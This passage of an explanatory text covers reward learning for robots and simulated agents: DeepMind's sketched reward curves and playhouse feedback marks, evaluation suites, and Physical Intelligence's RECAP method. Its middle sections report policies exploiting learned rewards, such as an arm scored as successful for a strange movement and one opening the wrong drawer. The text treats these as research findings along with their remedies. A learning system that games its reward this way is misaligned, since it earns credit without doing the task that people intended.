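The losses also don't compare partial progress across episodes, so the model has to generalise correctly without their help. If the robot does nothing useful for a whole episode, the sketch is flat and low, and no two frames differ enough in sketched reward to count. The success loss only requires predictions below 0.7. A model can therefore give every frame of this episode a reward of 0.65 without penalty, even if it gives less to a grasp in another episode.

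### Old recordings, new rewards

Once trained, the reward model scores every recording in the store, including those made for other purposes, a process called retrospective relabelling. For the stacking task, a month-old episode in which the arm lifted a green block but didn't stack it becomes an example of partial progress. A new task needs from a few hundred to about a thousand sketches, regardless of the store's size, and each recording can serve many tasks.

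Most of a random sample from the store would have little relevance to the current task. Cabi and colleagues therefore drew 75% of each training batch from the whole store and 25% from the recordings of the target task. If those recordings made up a tenth of the store, their share of a batch would be 25% + 7.5% = 32.5%.

The training algorithm was a standard reinforcement learning method, with one network for the policy and another for values. The value network predicted a distribution of possible future rewards, not only their average. Training included notably little protection against actions whose value the network overestimated. The policy didn't start from behavioural cloning, and no term in the training kept it near the recorded behaviour.

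### Results

The researchers tested lifting and stacking under three conditions. The normal condition used rectangular green blocks, which were common in the training data, and large red objects near the centre of the basket. The hard condition used more varied objects, and the red ones were smaller and less consistently placed. The third used green objects that had never appeared in training. An operator judged whether each attempt succeeded.

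| Trained on | Lifting: normal / hard / unseen | Stacking: normal / hard / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole store | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
| Store without random movements | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Recordings of the target task only | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |
| Whole store, values predicted as averages | 30% / 20% / 10% | 20% / 0% / 0% |

Each condition had ten starting positions, so a difference of ten percentage points is one attempt, and a gap of one or two attempts doesn't show that one version is better. Across all six conditions, the full method succeeded in 35 of 60 attempts, the version without random movements in 28, the version with averaged values in 8, and the version trained only on recordings of the target task in 1. The cloth policy had a larger test, with 50 random starting arrangements, and succeeded in 74%.

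The single success in 60 is notable because recordings of the target task most resemble the behaviour the policy should produce, and an imitator would do best with them. Cabi and colleagues conclude that varied data is essential for a standard algorithm to learn offline. Aimless and failed movements help because they leave fewer untried actions for the value network to overrate.

However, the task-only policies were also trained on less data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. An algorithm that stayed closer to the recorded behaviour might have done better with that data.

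### Failed demonstrations and reward delusions

About 15% of the demonstrations failed. Behavioural cloning would copy those failures, but here they do little harm, because the annotator draws a low or falling reward curve over them and the policy learns what to avoid. The person therefore doesn't have to demonstrate the task as well as imitation would require. In one stacking example, the policy finished faster than the human operator.

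The method requires more of the person as an evaluator, and early rounds went wrong at this step. Policies often exploited what Cabi and colleagues call delusions, where the reward model predicted high rewards for unwanted behaviour. The first sketches covered randomly chosen demonstrations, so the model had to extrapolate to anything a half-trained policy did differently. Robohub's *end to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* shows a similar case with a learned success classifier. The robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. It failed to do so, but it moved its arm in a peculiar way that was absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier put the probability of success at 1.0.

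A delusion is harder to correct than an overrated action because the reward is itself a prediction. When the robot acts, it can receive the same undeserved reward again, which reinforces the error instead of exposing it.

A person therefore has to spot the problem. In the DeepMind loop, an annotator sketched rewards for some of the episodes in which the delusion appeared, and the researchers retrained the reward model and then the policy. The predictions usually became satisfactory after two or three rounds. This is much the same idea as DAgger, applied to the reward model. For stacking, an early policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the next one tried to stack it, and the third succeeded. The method can correct only delusions that some policy has already exploited and that the annotator can recognize from the video.

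### A USB plug in one working day

Waiting for a full round of training before each repair is slow. In a separate experiment, Cabi and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy at the same time, while the arm ran and a person added sketches. The arm had to insert a USB plug into a computer port using only images from its wrist camera. Each attempt lasted up to 15 seconds and started from a random position within a 6 cm cube. A safety controller limited the force.

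The experiment began with 100 sketched demonstrations and used none of the old recordings. The policy passed 80% success within eight hours, averaged over three repetitions, and the annotator added only about 65 sketches during that time. The block tasks needed far more, but here the arm was confined to a space 8 cm wide and 15 cm high, where there are fewer strange situations to cover. The policy also worked after someone moved the socket, because the camera and the movements were relative to the wrist.

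### Tasks without a curve

Cabi and colleagues acknowledge that sketching only works for tasks in which a person can look at two moments and say which is closer to the goal. Cyclical tasks such as stirring don't allow this, because a spoon halfway round a pot looks the same on the first turn as on the twentieth. Tasks in which the right speed matters don't allow it either, since a single frame barely shows speed. The reward model had the same limitation as the sketched curve, because it scored each moment without any memory of earlier ones.

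Sketching may provide more detail than necessary, even where it works. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, a DeepMind follow-up, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) tested labels that take less effort on four tasks with a simulated arm. Policies trained using about 180 to 370 episodes marked only as successful did about as well as those whose reward model had labels for every frame of a much smaller set. The detailed labels still helped when successful episodes were rare. The labels came from the simulator and contained no human mistakes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of careless annotators. It did show that a noticeably imperfect reward model can still produce a useful policy.

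### What replaced the drawings

By 2026, most large reward models took their progress labels from elapsed time. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained one on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. In an expert demonstration, frame $t$ of $T$ gets a progress label of $t/T$. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses the same method, with eleven frames per video. Labeling this way takes no human effort, but it makes no sense for a failed attempt, in which the last frame may be the worst.

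Robometer handles failures through comparisons, much as the 2019 ranking loss did, but it compares whole attempts. It learns to rank a success above a failure at the same task, and a video played forwards above one partly rewound. On unfamiliar scenes, training on progress alone gave a rank correlation of 0.31 with the true order of attempts. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and also adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. When Robometer supplied the reward for further training on a real arm, it helped raise a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, in tests of 20 attempts.

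Some researchers still ask people to judge individual moments but no longer ask for numbers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARM* that scoring each frame from 0 to 1 is tiring and that annotators disagree about what progress means. Their annotators instead mark a stretch of video as progressing, regressing or stagnant, which gives only the direction of the curve. A model trained on these marks reconstructs the full curve and weights the recorded actions by the gain that follows them. The resulting policy folded towels and put them in a box with a 99.4% success rate.

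The falling parts of the curve, where the robot loses progress, are still difficult to detect. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, and none reliably detected lost progress. Robometer detected 26% of these losses. The best evaluators were much better at ranking finished attempts, so they are more useful for choosing which recordings to train on than for rewarding every movement.

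Delusions have also persisted despite the change of method. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success did not have this side effect. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores far above the usual failure, in which little happens, so training turned idle failures into both successes and wrong openings. On a real arm, success rose from 10.8% before training to 17.5% after, but wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%, an increase that the success rate alone would not reveal.

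Their fix needs no new labels. A simulator redraws each attempt with all objects in their original places except those the instruction names. Robometer then scores the redrawn images, in which opening the wrong drawer looks the same as doing nothing. This removed the side effect and kept the gain in success, but it requires a simulator that can redraw the scene.

Drawing rewards on video, the 2019 remedy, still looks sound for subtler faults such as spilling or a rough grip. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human judges. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly on pick-and-place tasks but only 52–62% when the robot had to use a tool, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers then tried to improve one of the models. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped, but videos of failures with a reward for each moment raised its accuracy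 by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. The model proposed several versions of those rewards, so nobody drew them by hand, and the researchers kept one that agreed with a person's preference between two attempts.

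## People as players, partners and judges: DeepMind's simulated playhouse

In DeepMind's playhouse project, hundreds of people made up tasks, put them to an agent in everyday English and judged the results, whereas researchers had chosen the three tasks that the company's robot arm learned. The playhouse is a 3D game world with randomly arranged rooms full of furniture, toys and household objects. Two players each control an avatar that can walk around, grasp and turn objects, and send text messages. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers.

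Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, recorded pairs of people playing in five-minute episodes. One player, the setter, gave instructions to the other, the solver. Some setters could ask for anything, while others received a prompt, such as asking the solver to count something, and worked out the details after exploring the house. The prompts kept people from settling into a few favourite tasks. The recordings came to 2.94 years of play, with almost 780,000 different instructions. One setter told the solver to use any object to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that the ball rolled towards a clock.

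Nobody could write a program to score every request of this kind, so the researchers began with behavioural cloning of the human solvers. The agent also learned to tell whether an image and a message came from the same episode, which improved its performance in unfamiliar houses. In live tests with a human setter, it succeeded in over 70% of interactions, which was 75% of the human solvers' success rate. The setters treated it much as they had treated human partners and did not look for weaknesses. The agent could learn new skills from little extra data, needing about an hour of human play to learn to clear a surface and less than 12 hours to learn to handle a drum.

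But players were idle 69% of the time on average, and behavioural cloning gives a moment of standing still the same weight as a well-timed grasp. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) notes that imitation agents also didn't reliably take shortcuts or handle objects more deftly than an average player. Reinforcement learning can address both problems, but it needs a reward.

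### Marking progress and mistakes

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) had people give instructions to an agent trained by imitation. In some episodes, a second person took over when the agent clearly failed.

Raters then marked moments of progress or regression in the recordings. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, the solver earned a positive mark each for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. It earned a negative mark for picking up something else, wandering into the wrong room or knocking things over. Raters also marked what the solver said, and a relevant question, such as which of two balls the setter meant, counted as progress. They made 5.1 million marks over 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode. Most episodes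 had only one rater.

A mark has no magnitude, unlike a point on a sketched reward curve. Marking also spares the rater from comparing two whole attempts, which is the more common way to collect preferences. Such comparisons work well when both attempts share a starting point and a goal. But two playhouse episodes differ in their rooms, conversations and tasks, and it is hard to say whether a neat tower in one is better than a correct answer in the other. Abramson and colleagues therefore compared moments within a single episode. If a positive mark lay between two moments, they assumed the rater preferred the later one.

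### The inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model

The reward model gives each moment $t$ a utility $U(x_{\le t})$, where $x_{\le t}$ is everything the solver has seen and read so far. Unlike the 2019 reward model, this one has a memory, which it needs to keep track of the instruction. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns a difference in utility into the probability that a person prefers moment 2 to moment 1:

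$$P(2 \succ 1)=\sigma(U_2-U_1),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. For two moments in the same episode, with moment 2 the later one, the training loss is

$$L=\begin{cases}-\ln\sigma(U_2-U_1) & \text{if all marks between them are positive,}\\ -\ln\sigma(U_1-U_2) & \text{if all marks between them are negative,}\\ C\,(U_2-U_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks between them,}\end{cases}$$

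where the constant $C$ sets the weight of unmarked stretches. Training skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them.

Suppose the setter asks for a tissue roll in the bathtub. The solver picks up the roll, drops it, and then gets it into the tub. A half-trained model might give these utilities:

| Moment | Mark since the previous moment | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: solver approaches the roll | – | 0.2 |
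| B: solver holds the roll | positive | 1.0 |
| C: roll lies on the floor | negative | 1.3 |
| D: roll lies in the tub | positive | 2.0 |

The loss is 0.37 for the pair A and B, 0.85 for B and C, and 0.40 for C and D. It is highest for B and C because the model rates the dropped roll above the held one, so training will mainly raise B's score and lower C's. The other two pairs are in the right order but still have some loss because this loss, unlike the hinge losses of 2019, never quite reaches zero.

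The reward for each step is the change in utility, $r_t=U(x_{\le t+1})-U(x_{\le t})$. If the trained model assigns utilities of 0, 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5, the solver receives +1.5 for the grasp, −1.0 for the drop and +2.0 for the finish. The total of 2.5 is the last utility minus the first. An agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll, provided the utility returns to the same value each time. The model doesn't guarantee this, since utility depends on the whole history and not only on where the roll is now.

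The third line of the loss keeps utility flat where nobody clicked. This prevents stray rewards for walking around, but training also treats a mistake as neutral if the rater misses it.

For each episode, the researchers added an artificial negative example with a probability of one third, replacing the setter's instruction or the solver's reply with one from another episode. This teaches the model to give a low score even to flawless behaviour if it answers a different request. They also tried a more direct reward model that predicted the raters' clicks at each time step. Agents trained with it did better than those trained by imitation but significantly worse than those trained with utilities.

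### Practising with a recorded setter

Unlike the robot arm, the playhouse agent did its reinforcement learning online, acting in the simulator throughout. Only the setter came from stored data. Learning directly from live human partners would have taken far too many interactions.

In setter replay, the software picks a recorded episode, rebuilds the house as it was at the start, and plays back the setter's movements and messages while the agent, as solver, chooses its own actions. The reward model scores each step. Training started from the imitation agent and continued to use recordings of human pairs alongside the new rewards.

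A recorded setter can't respond to what the agent does. If the agent asks which ball to fetch, it gets no answer unless the original solver asked the same thing. A slow agent may receive the next instruction before it has finished the current one. The agent can practise only on requests that someone has already made.

Abramson and colleagues therefore also trained setters by behavioural cloning. These artificial setters can invent new requests and respond to the solver, though a request is useful only if it makes sense and is possible in that house. Solvers trained with them did about as well when working with people as solvers trained with recordings. By 2025, Google DeepMind was using models for more of the loop. In *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), an agent trained partly in the playhouse improved itself in new game worlds, with one Gemini model proposing tasks and another assigning rewards.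 Human play still made up most of the agent's original training data.

### Results with people

When people set the tasks, the agent trained by imitation and reinforcement learning succeeded in 89% of live interactions. Abramson and colleagues report this as 92% of the human rate in one place and 93% in another, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent also finished faster than the one trained by imitation alone. On an automated test of placing one object next to another, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate, while further imitation training had not raised it. The gains were larger for movement than for answering questions.

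For comparison, the researchers trained another agent on rewards that a program computed for six simple tasks, such as lifting and counting. It did well on those tasks but scored poorly when people judged it on instructions from real episodes, presumably because its training had not covered the variety of things people ask for.

As with the robot arm, the reward model needs new human judgements when the agent's behaviour changes. The researchers tested repeated rounds of human judgement and retraining on one task, building towers. The imitation agent succeeded in 28% of tests. People then asked it for towers in 55,000 episodes, raters marked these episodes, and a new agent trained on the resulting rewards reached 57%. After another 66,000 episodes with that agent, the next one reached 72%, compared with 61% for human players.

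The improvement from round to round is the project's best evidence that the loop can keep working after the first reward model. But it took about 10,000 hours of play (121,000 episodes at five minutes each), all for building towers.

### The Standardised Test Suite

Live tests are slow as well. The team used about 2,200 five-minute episodes to evaluate each agent, or some 180 hours, and then had to start again for the next one. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, built the Standardised Test Suite to get similar information for less work:

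1. The researchers choose moments from recorded episodes between people, ten for each of 16 categories.
2. The simulator replays the lead-up, and the agent receives the same images, messages and past actions as the original solver.
3. At a fixed point, usually after the instruction, the agent takes control and continues for a set time. It does this ten times for each moment.
4. Raters watch the 1,600 recordings and mark the first success or failure in each. The agent's score is its share of successes.

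Raters can skip through a video, and nobody has to think up instructions. An evaluation therefore took less than a sixth of the human hours needed for live testing. The suite also works for agents too slow to play in real time, including the team's largest.

To see which of the quicker tests best predicted live results, the researchers compared each test's ranking of their agents with the live ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the agents in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

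| Test | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 |
| Log probability of human actions | 0.46 |

Log probability measures how well the agent predicts what a human solver did next. It did worst of the measures compared, probably because most of those actions are idle or unimportant, and a wrong choice at the one moment that matters hardly changes the average. In the 2021 experiments, agents saved when their predictions on held-out data were best always did worse with people than agents trained for longer.

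Scripted tasks come closer to what people want but depend on a programmer's definition of success. The programmer has to specify how high a solver must lift a table, and whether "cyan" is an acceptable answer when the stored colour is blue. Correcting the definition for one counting task changed scores by up to 30%.

The figure of 0.81 covers agents of very different ability, and telling weak agents from strong ones is easier than ranking agents of similar ability. Guessing can also raise an agent's score. An agent without vision did fairly well on questions, many of which had only a few plausible answers, but failed almost all the instructions. Because the setter does nothing after the agent takes control, the suite can't test conversation or handing over an object. It also depends on restoring an exact earlier state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

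### Easier questions for weaker agents

Abramson and colleagues noticed that people gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. Suppose a strong agent succeeds in 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak agent in 80% and 40%. On an even mix, they score 75% and 60%. But if people give the weak agent hard tasks only a fifth of the time, its score rises to 72% and the gap shrinks from 15 points to three. People may do this out of politeness or impatience, without noticing. A live success rate therefore partly measures how people adapted to the agent, and comparisons between agents may understate progress.

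The suite gives every agent the same instructions. For the reinforcement learning experiments, the team built a harder version from 162 episodes in which setters had tried to challenge the agent. In live interactions and on the original suite, solvers trained with artificial setters matched those trained with recorded ones, but they did significantly worse on the harder version.

### How good is an average human?

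People who played the solver on the original suite scored only about 73%, although experts came close to 100%. The researchers reviewed 100 of the failures to find out why.

| Source | Reason | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt | 25 |
| Player | Was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
| Player | Could not control the avatar | 2 |
| Rater | Applied strict criteria | 15 |
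| Rater | Found the answer ambiguous | 15 |
| Rater | Marked a success as a failure | 11 |

Most of these failures are weak evidence of how well people can do the task. A quarter of the players made no attempt, and others struggled with the controls. The strict raters rejected a row of plants because one lay on its side, or failed a solver for typing an unnecessary message. If the sample is typical, the raters' verdicts account for about 11 of the 27 points that separate the average player from a perfect score. The review covered only failures, so it excluded any bad attempts that raters had passed.

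"Above human level" is therefore a weaker result than it sounds. The 61% for human tower builders probably reflects some of the same problems, and an agent that always tries and knows the controls has an advantage over people who don't.

On reference episodes with known answers, raters' accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, was close to 90%. If they misjudge 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an agent with a true success rate $p$ scores $0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.1+0.8p$. A perfect agent then scores 90%, and the gap between any two agents shrinks by a fifth. The agents' ranking stays the same as long as raters have the same error rates for every agent.

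Software could take over some of this judging, but early attempts worked only on familiar requests. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on about 547,000 playhouse recordings with human verdicts. One was a specialised design and the other started from Flamingo, a large model already trained on images and text. On known tasks, both had a balanced accuracy of 81–85%, close to the 88% or so for people. That held even when new agents performed the tasks. On tasks absent from the training data, such as arranging objects in a square after training on arcs and triangles, the specialised network's accuracy fell to 49.9%, no better than guessing, and the Flamingo version's fell to 59.3%.

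### Short-sighted marks

Raters find it easier to judge what just happened than what it will lead to. Abramson and colleagues warn that their method may therefore produce myopic agents, which avoid an action raters have often marked as a mistake even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

The loss function makes this worse. Suppose the setter wants a drum that lies under three books. A rater sees the solver throw each book on the floor and marks three regressions, then marks one success when the solver brings the drum. Because both kinds of mark lie between the start and the finish, training skips the comparison between those two moments. No term in the loss requires the finished task to have a higher utility than the untouched pile of books. The model has to infer this from other episodes, and if it gets this wrong, the agent does better by standing still. Discounting adds to the problem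 because training reduces the weight of future rewards by 4% per step. A reward 50 steps away counts for 13% as much as an immediate one.

Later reward models for robots also have difficulty judging how much a setback matters. In the evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested, scores during an attempt tended to follow how far along the attempt was more closely than the actual state of the task.

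Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, add the missing long view by having annotators mark the end of each subtask as well as stretches of poor or failed execution. Progress is

$$P=\frac{k+p}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of subtasks, $k$ the number already complete and $p$ the progress on the current one, from 0 to 1. In assembling a model aeroplane with nine subtasks, a robot that has finished six and is halfway through inserting a screw has reached 6.5/9. If it drops the screw, progress falls to 6/9 at once and stays there until the robot recovers. Simply adding up positive and negative marks could leave progress near 6.5/9, or push it far below 6/9 if the robot fumbles for a long time.

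In a study with 12 annotators, these labels took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 for numerical scores. Reviewers accepted 90% of them without changes, compared with 76% of the numerical scores. Marking only the quality of execution took 1.4 minutes, so the subtask boundaries added very little work. Mao and colleagues had found that marking boundaries was much slower. In an eight-hour shift, their annotators could label 250 recordings as progressing, regressing or stagnant, but could divide only 100 into subtasks. The two studies may differ because of the labelling software or the tasks, since a screw in its hole is a clearer endpoint than a flattened towel.

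Cao and colleagues' formula assumes that completed subtasks stay complete. If the robot knocks off a wing while inserting the screw, attaching the wing still counts as complete. The method also needs an ordered list of subtasks, which is easy to write for a model aeroplane but not for the requests people invented in the playhouse.

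## Laundry, espresso and boxes: the RECAP method, 2025

In November 2025, Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, introduced RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies") and $\pi^*_{0.6}$, the model they trained with it. Unlike the playhouse raters, who marked many moments in each episode, RECAP's raters judge each attempt once, as a success or failure. The researchers use a value function to work out which of the thousands of movements in the attempt helped.

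A vision-language-action model such as $\pi^*_{0.6}$ is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It starts as a network trained on images and text, then learns to act from recordings of many robots doing many tasks.

$\pi^*_{0.6}$ controls two arms that have two-fingered grippers and sends them 50 commands a second. It first generates a short description of the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then the movements for it.

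### How a round works

1. Before any particular task, a computer trains the value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and kinds of robot.
2. People demonstrate the target task, and the policy learns to imitate them.
3. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and can take over.
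4. The computer retrains the value function on everything recorded for that task so far.
5. The value function scores the recorded actions, and the computer retrains the policy on all of them, good and bad.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat.

All training happens offline, between rounds of data collection. People assess several aspects of each attempt, such as the quality of a fold or whether a box is damaged, and these assessments are combined into a single yes-or-no label. Failed attempts stay in the dataset so that the value function can learn what leads to failure.

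### From one label to a score for every action

A ten-minute attempt at assembling a box contains 30,000 commands and gets one label. RECAP turns the label into the reward described earlier: −1 for every step except the last, which gets 0 for a success or a large penalty for a failure. The size of the penalty determines how much speed is worth giving up for reliability. If a failure is penalized as much as 1,000 extra steps, a shortcut that saves 20 steps is worth taking only if it raises the risk of failure by less than two percentage points.

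For an attempt that is certain to succeed, the value is minus the number of steps left. RECAP divides the predictions by the length of the longest attempt, so that values for short and long tasks all lie between −1 and 0. The network assigns a probability to each of 201 bins in this range, and the value is the probability-weighted average of the bins.

Suppose the longest attempt lasts 1,000 steps and a shirt lies half folded on the table. From positions like this one, 70% of recorded attempts succeeded after another 200 steps and the other 30% failed. A well-trained network assigns a probability of 70% to the bin at −0.2 and 30% to the bin at −1. The value is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.44.

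The network learns these probabilities from how the recorded attempts ended. It never has to estimate the value of an action that nobody tried, so RECAP avoids the main difficulty of offline reinforcement learning. However, the value describes the mixture of people and old policies that produced the stored data, rather than the current policy. Amin and colleagues concede that a value function that also takes the action as input could do better in principle, but they found theirs simple and reliable.

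Rescued attempts can still lead the value function to rate mistakes too highly, as with the slipping phone. *Value as Memory* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also trains on advantages, addresses this by using each rescued attempt twice. One copy stops at the takeover with no reward, and the other continues to the end. The value function then learns both that the robot was in trouble and that recovery was possible.

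The advantage compares two predictions made $N$ steps apart:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $o_t$ what the robot observes at step $t$ and $V$ the value. Take $N=10$ and count in steps, without the rescaling. The value function predicts that 40 steps remain. If it predicts 25 after ten more steps, the advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = +5, because the robot made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten. If it predicts 38, the advantage is −10 − 38 + 40 = −8. A robot that progresses exactly as predicted has 30 steps left and an advantage of zero.

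For the target tasks, RECAP uses $N=50$, or one second of movement. During pretraining, it instead compares the prediction with the attempt's actual outcome. This comparison is noisier but needs only one prediction per training example, and there is enough data for the noise to average out.

Changes in value can help trace a failure to its cause, which Sirius could not do with the tilted gear. In an example from Amin and colleagues, the robot picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket for the ground coffee, at a bad angle and then struggles to insert it. A good value function's estimate drops at the grasp, so the grasp gets a low advantage.

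The value function can do this only if it generalises. *SimPT* (2026), a simulation framework for testing such methods, points out that RECAP scores the same attempts it trained the value function on, so the value function may overfit. A network that had memorised an attempt would predict 40 steps when 40 remained and 30 ten steps later. The advantage would be −10 − 30 + 40 = 0 throughout the attempt, for mistakes as well as good moves. Amin and colleagues guard against overfitting by mixing some images and text from the web into the value function's training. When a real robot had to plug in an Ethernet cable, the refined scoring in *SimPT* succeeded in all 18 scenarios that standard RECAP solved, and in others as well.

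### Training on everything, with a tag

RECAP next gives each action the short text tag described earlier, positive if the action's advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The threshold usually puts about 40% of the robot's own actions in the positive group, so a positive tag means the action was better than most of what the robot did. An action with an advantage above zero can still get a negative tag, for example if its advantage is +5 and the threshold is +6. For T-shirts and shorts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, Amin and colleagues tagged only about 10% of actions as positive.

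To train the policy on the tagged actions, the computer minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)+\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid I,o,\ell)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $I$ the tag and $\alpha$ a weight. In practice, training hides the tag from 30% of the examples instead of setting $\alpha$, and the same network learns to act with and without it. At work, the robot needs only the positive tag and not the value function, so the method adds no delay.

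A made-up example shows why this improves on imitation. In 30% of recordings, the robot picks up a shirt by the shoulders, and 80% of those grasps have a positive tag. In the other 70% it picks up the shirt by the hem, and 20% of those have a positive tag. Plain imitation uses the shoulders 30% of the time. Among positive examples, the share is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx 63\%,$$

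so a policy that receives the positive tag uses the shoulders about twice as often. It still can't pick up the shirt by a sleeve if no recording shows that, which keeps it close to the data.

The designers can sharpen the preference further when the robot runs, by exaggerating the difference between the tagged and untagged policies:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\propto\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid I,o,\ell)}{\pi(a\mid o,\ell)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

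Setting $\beta=1$ gives the policy with the positive tag, and $\beta=2$ raises the share of shoulder grasps in the example to 87%. High values can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so Amin and colleagues mainly adjust the threshold and, where they use $\beta$ at all, keep it between 1.5 and 2.5.

### Every correction counts as good

Corrections always get the positive tag, regardless of the threshold. Suppose half of the hem grasps in the shirt example came from an operator who took over and happened to prefer the hem. Tagging all of those as positive raises the positive share of hem grasps from 20% to 60%. The policy then uses the shoulders only 36% of the time, which removes most of the improvement over plain imitation.

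Amin and colleagues warn that expert corrections vary in quality, that taking over interrupts a running task, and that corrections don't improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it is unlikely to find by itself. In the conference version of July 2026, they describe the positive tag as a deliberate choice modelled on DAgger, which treats the expert as correct, and leave a more general rule to future work.

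One argument for the override is that a correction often starts from a situation that is rare in the stored data, where the value function's predictions are least reliable. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, keeps the rule so that training always reinforces recoveries. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, also keeps it in the version of RECAP it uses for comparison, as does *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model for tabletop tasks. Unlike the original, *Meituan-Robotics-0* trains its policy only on successful attempts, although its value function learns from failures. None of this establishes how good real corrections are, but other researchers have measured that directly.

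### Why each round starts afresh

After each round of data collection, RECAP trains the value function and policy on all the accumulated data, starting from their pretrained versions rather than the previous round's networks. Amin and colleagues found that this helps avoid drift, the gradual build-up of errors over successive rounds.

Suppose the first value function wrongly scores tugging at sleeves as good, and the policy learns to do it. If the second round continued from that policy, the habit could persist even after a better value function had changed the tags. When the second round starts afresh, only the recordings carry over, and the sleeve-tugging in them now has a negative tag. Starting afresh doesn't fix the effect of a bad correction, because the correction gets a positive tag again in every round.

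Each round takes about 200 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, though this ranges from 20 to 520 hours depending on the task and the amount of data. Amin and colleagues think that continuing training from the previous round's model might also work.

### Tasks and results

In the T-shirt task, the robot takes a crumpled T-shirt or pair of shorts from a basket, folds it and puts it on a stack. The diverse laundry task covers 11 kinds of item, but the measurements use only button-up shirts, one of the hardest. To make a double espresso, the robot grinds and tamps the coffee, locks the portafilter into the machine, puts a cup in place, extracts the shot and serves it. Dropping the portafilter or spilling coffee counts as failure. In the box task, which took place in a factory, the robot folds a flat cardboard sheet into a box, labels it and places it in a crate.

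| Task | Time limit | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 per round | none |
| Diverse laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 |
| Boxes | 600 s | 600 per round | 360 per round |

The T-shirt and box tasks had two rounds of data collection, and the espresso task had one. Nobody corrected the robot during the T-shirt task because it was already nearly as fast as the expert, which made useful corrections hard to give.

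The final policy more than doubled throughput on diverse laundry and espresso and roughly halved failures, compared with the policy that learned from demonstrations alone. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it depends on both speed and reliability. Raising the success rate from 80% to 90%, for example, would halve failures but raise throughput by only an eighth at the same speed. Doubling throughput at that level of reliability also requires much faster attempts, which the penalty of 1 per step encourages.

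Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except diverse laundry, although some individual stages of the box task stayed at about 90%. In most of the remaining box failures, the robot ran out of time. On T-shirts, the first round raised success above 90%, the second mainly added speed, and throughput grew by 50% over the two rounds. For boxes, throughput fell after the first round, despite almost a thousand new attempts, and doubled in the second.

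The robots also worked for long stretches. One made espresso for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and a third assembled and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs suggest the policies are usable, but the measured trials are better evidence of how often they succeed. Those trials took place in the same settings as the data collection, so the success rates don't show how much the policies would improve in another kitchen or factory.

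#### Weighting and policy gradients

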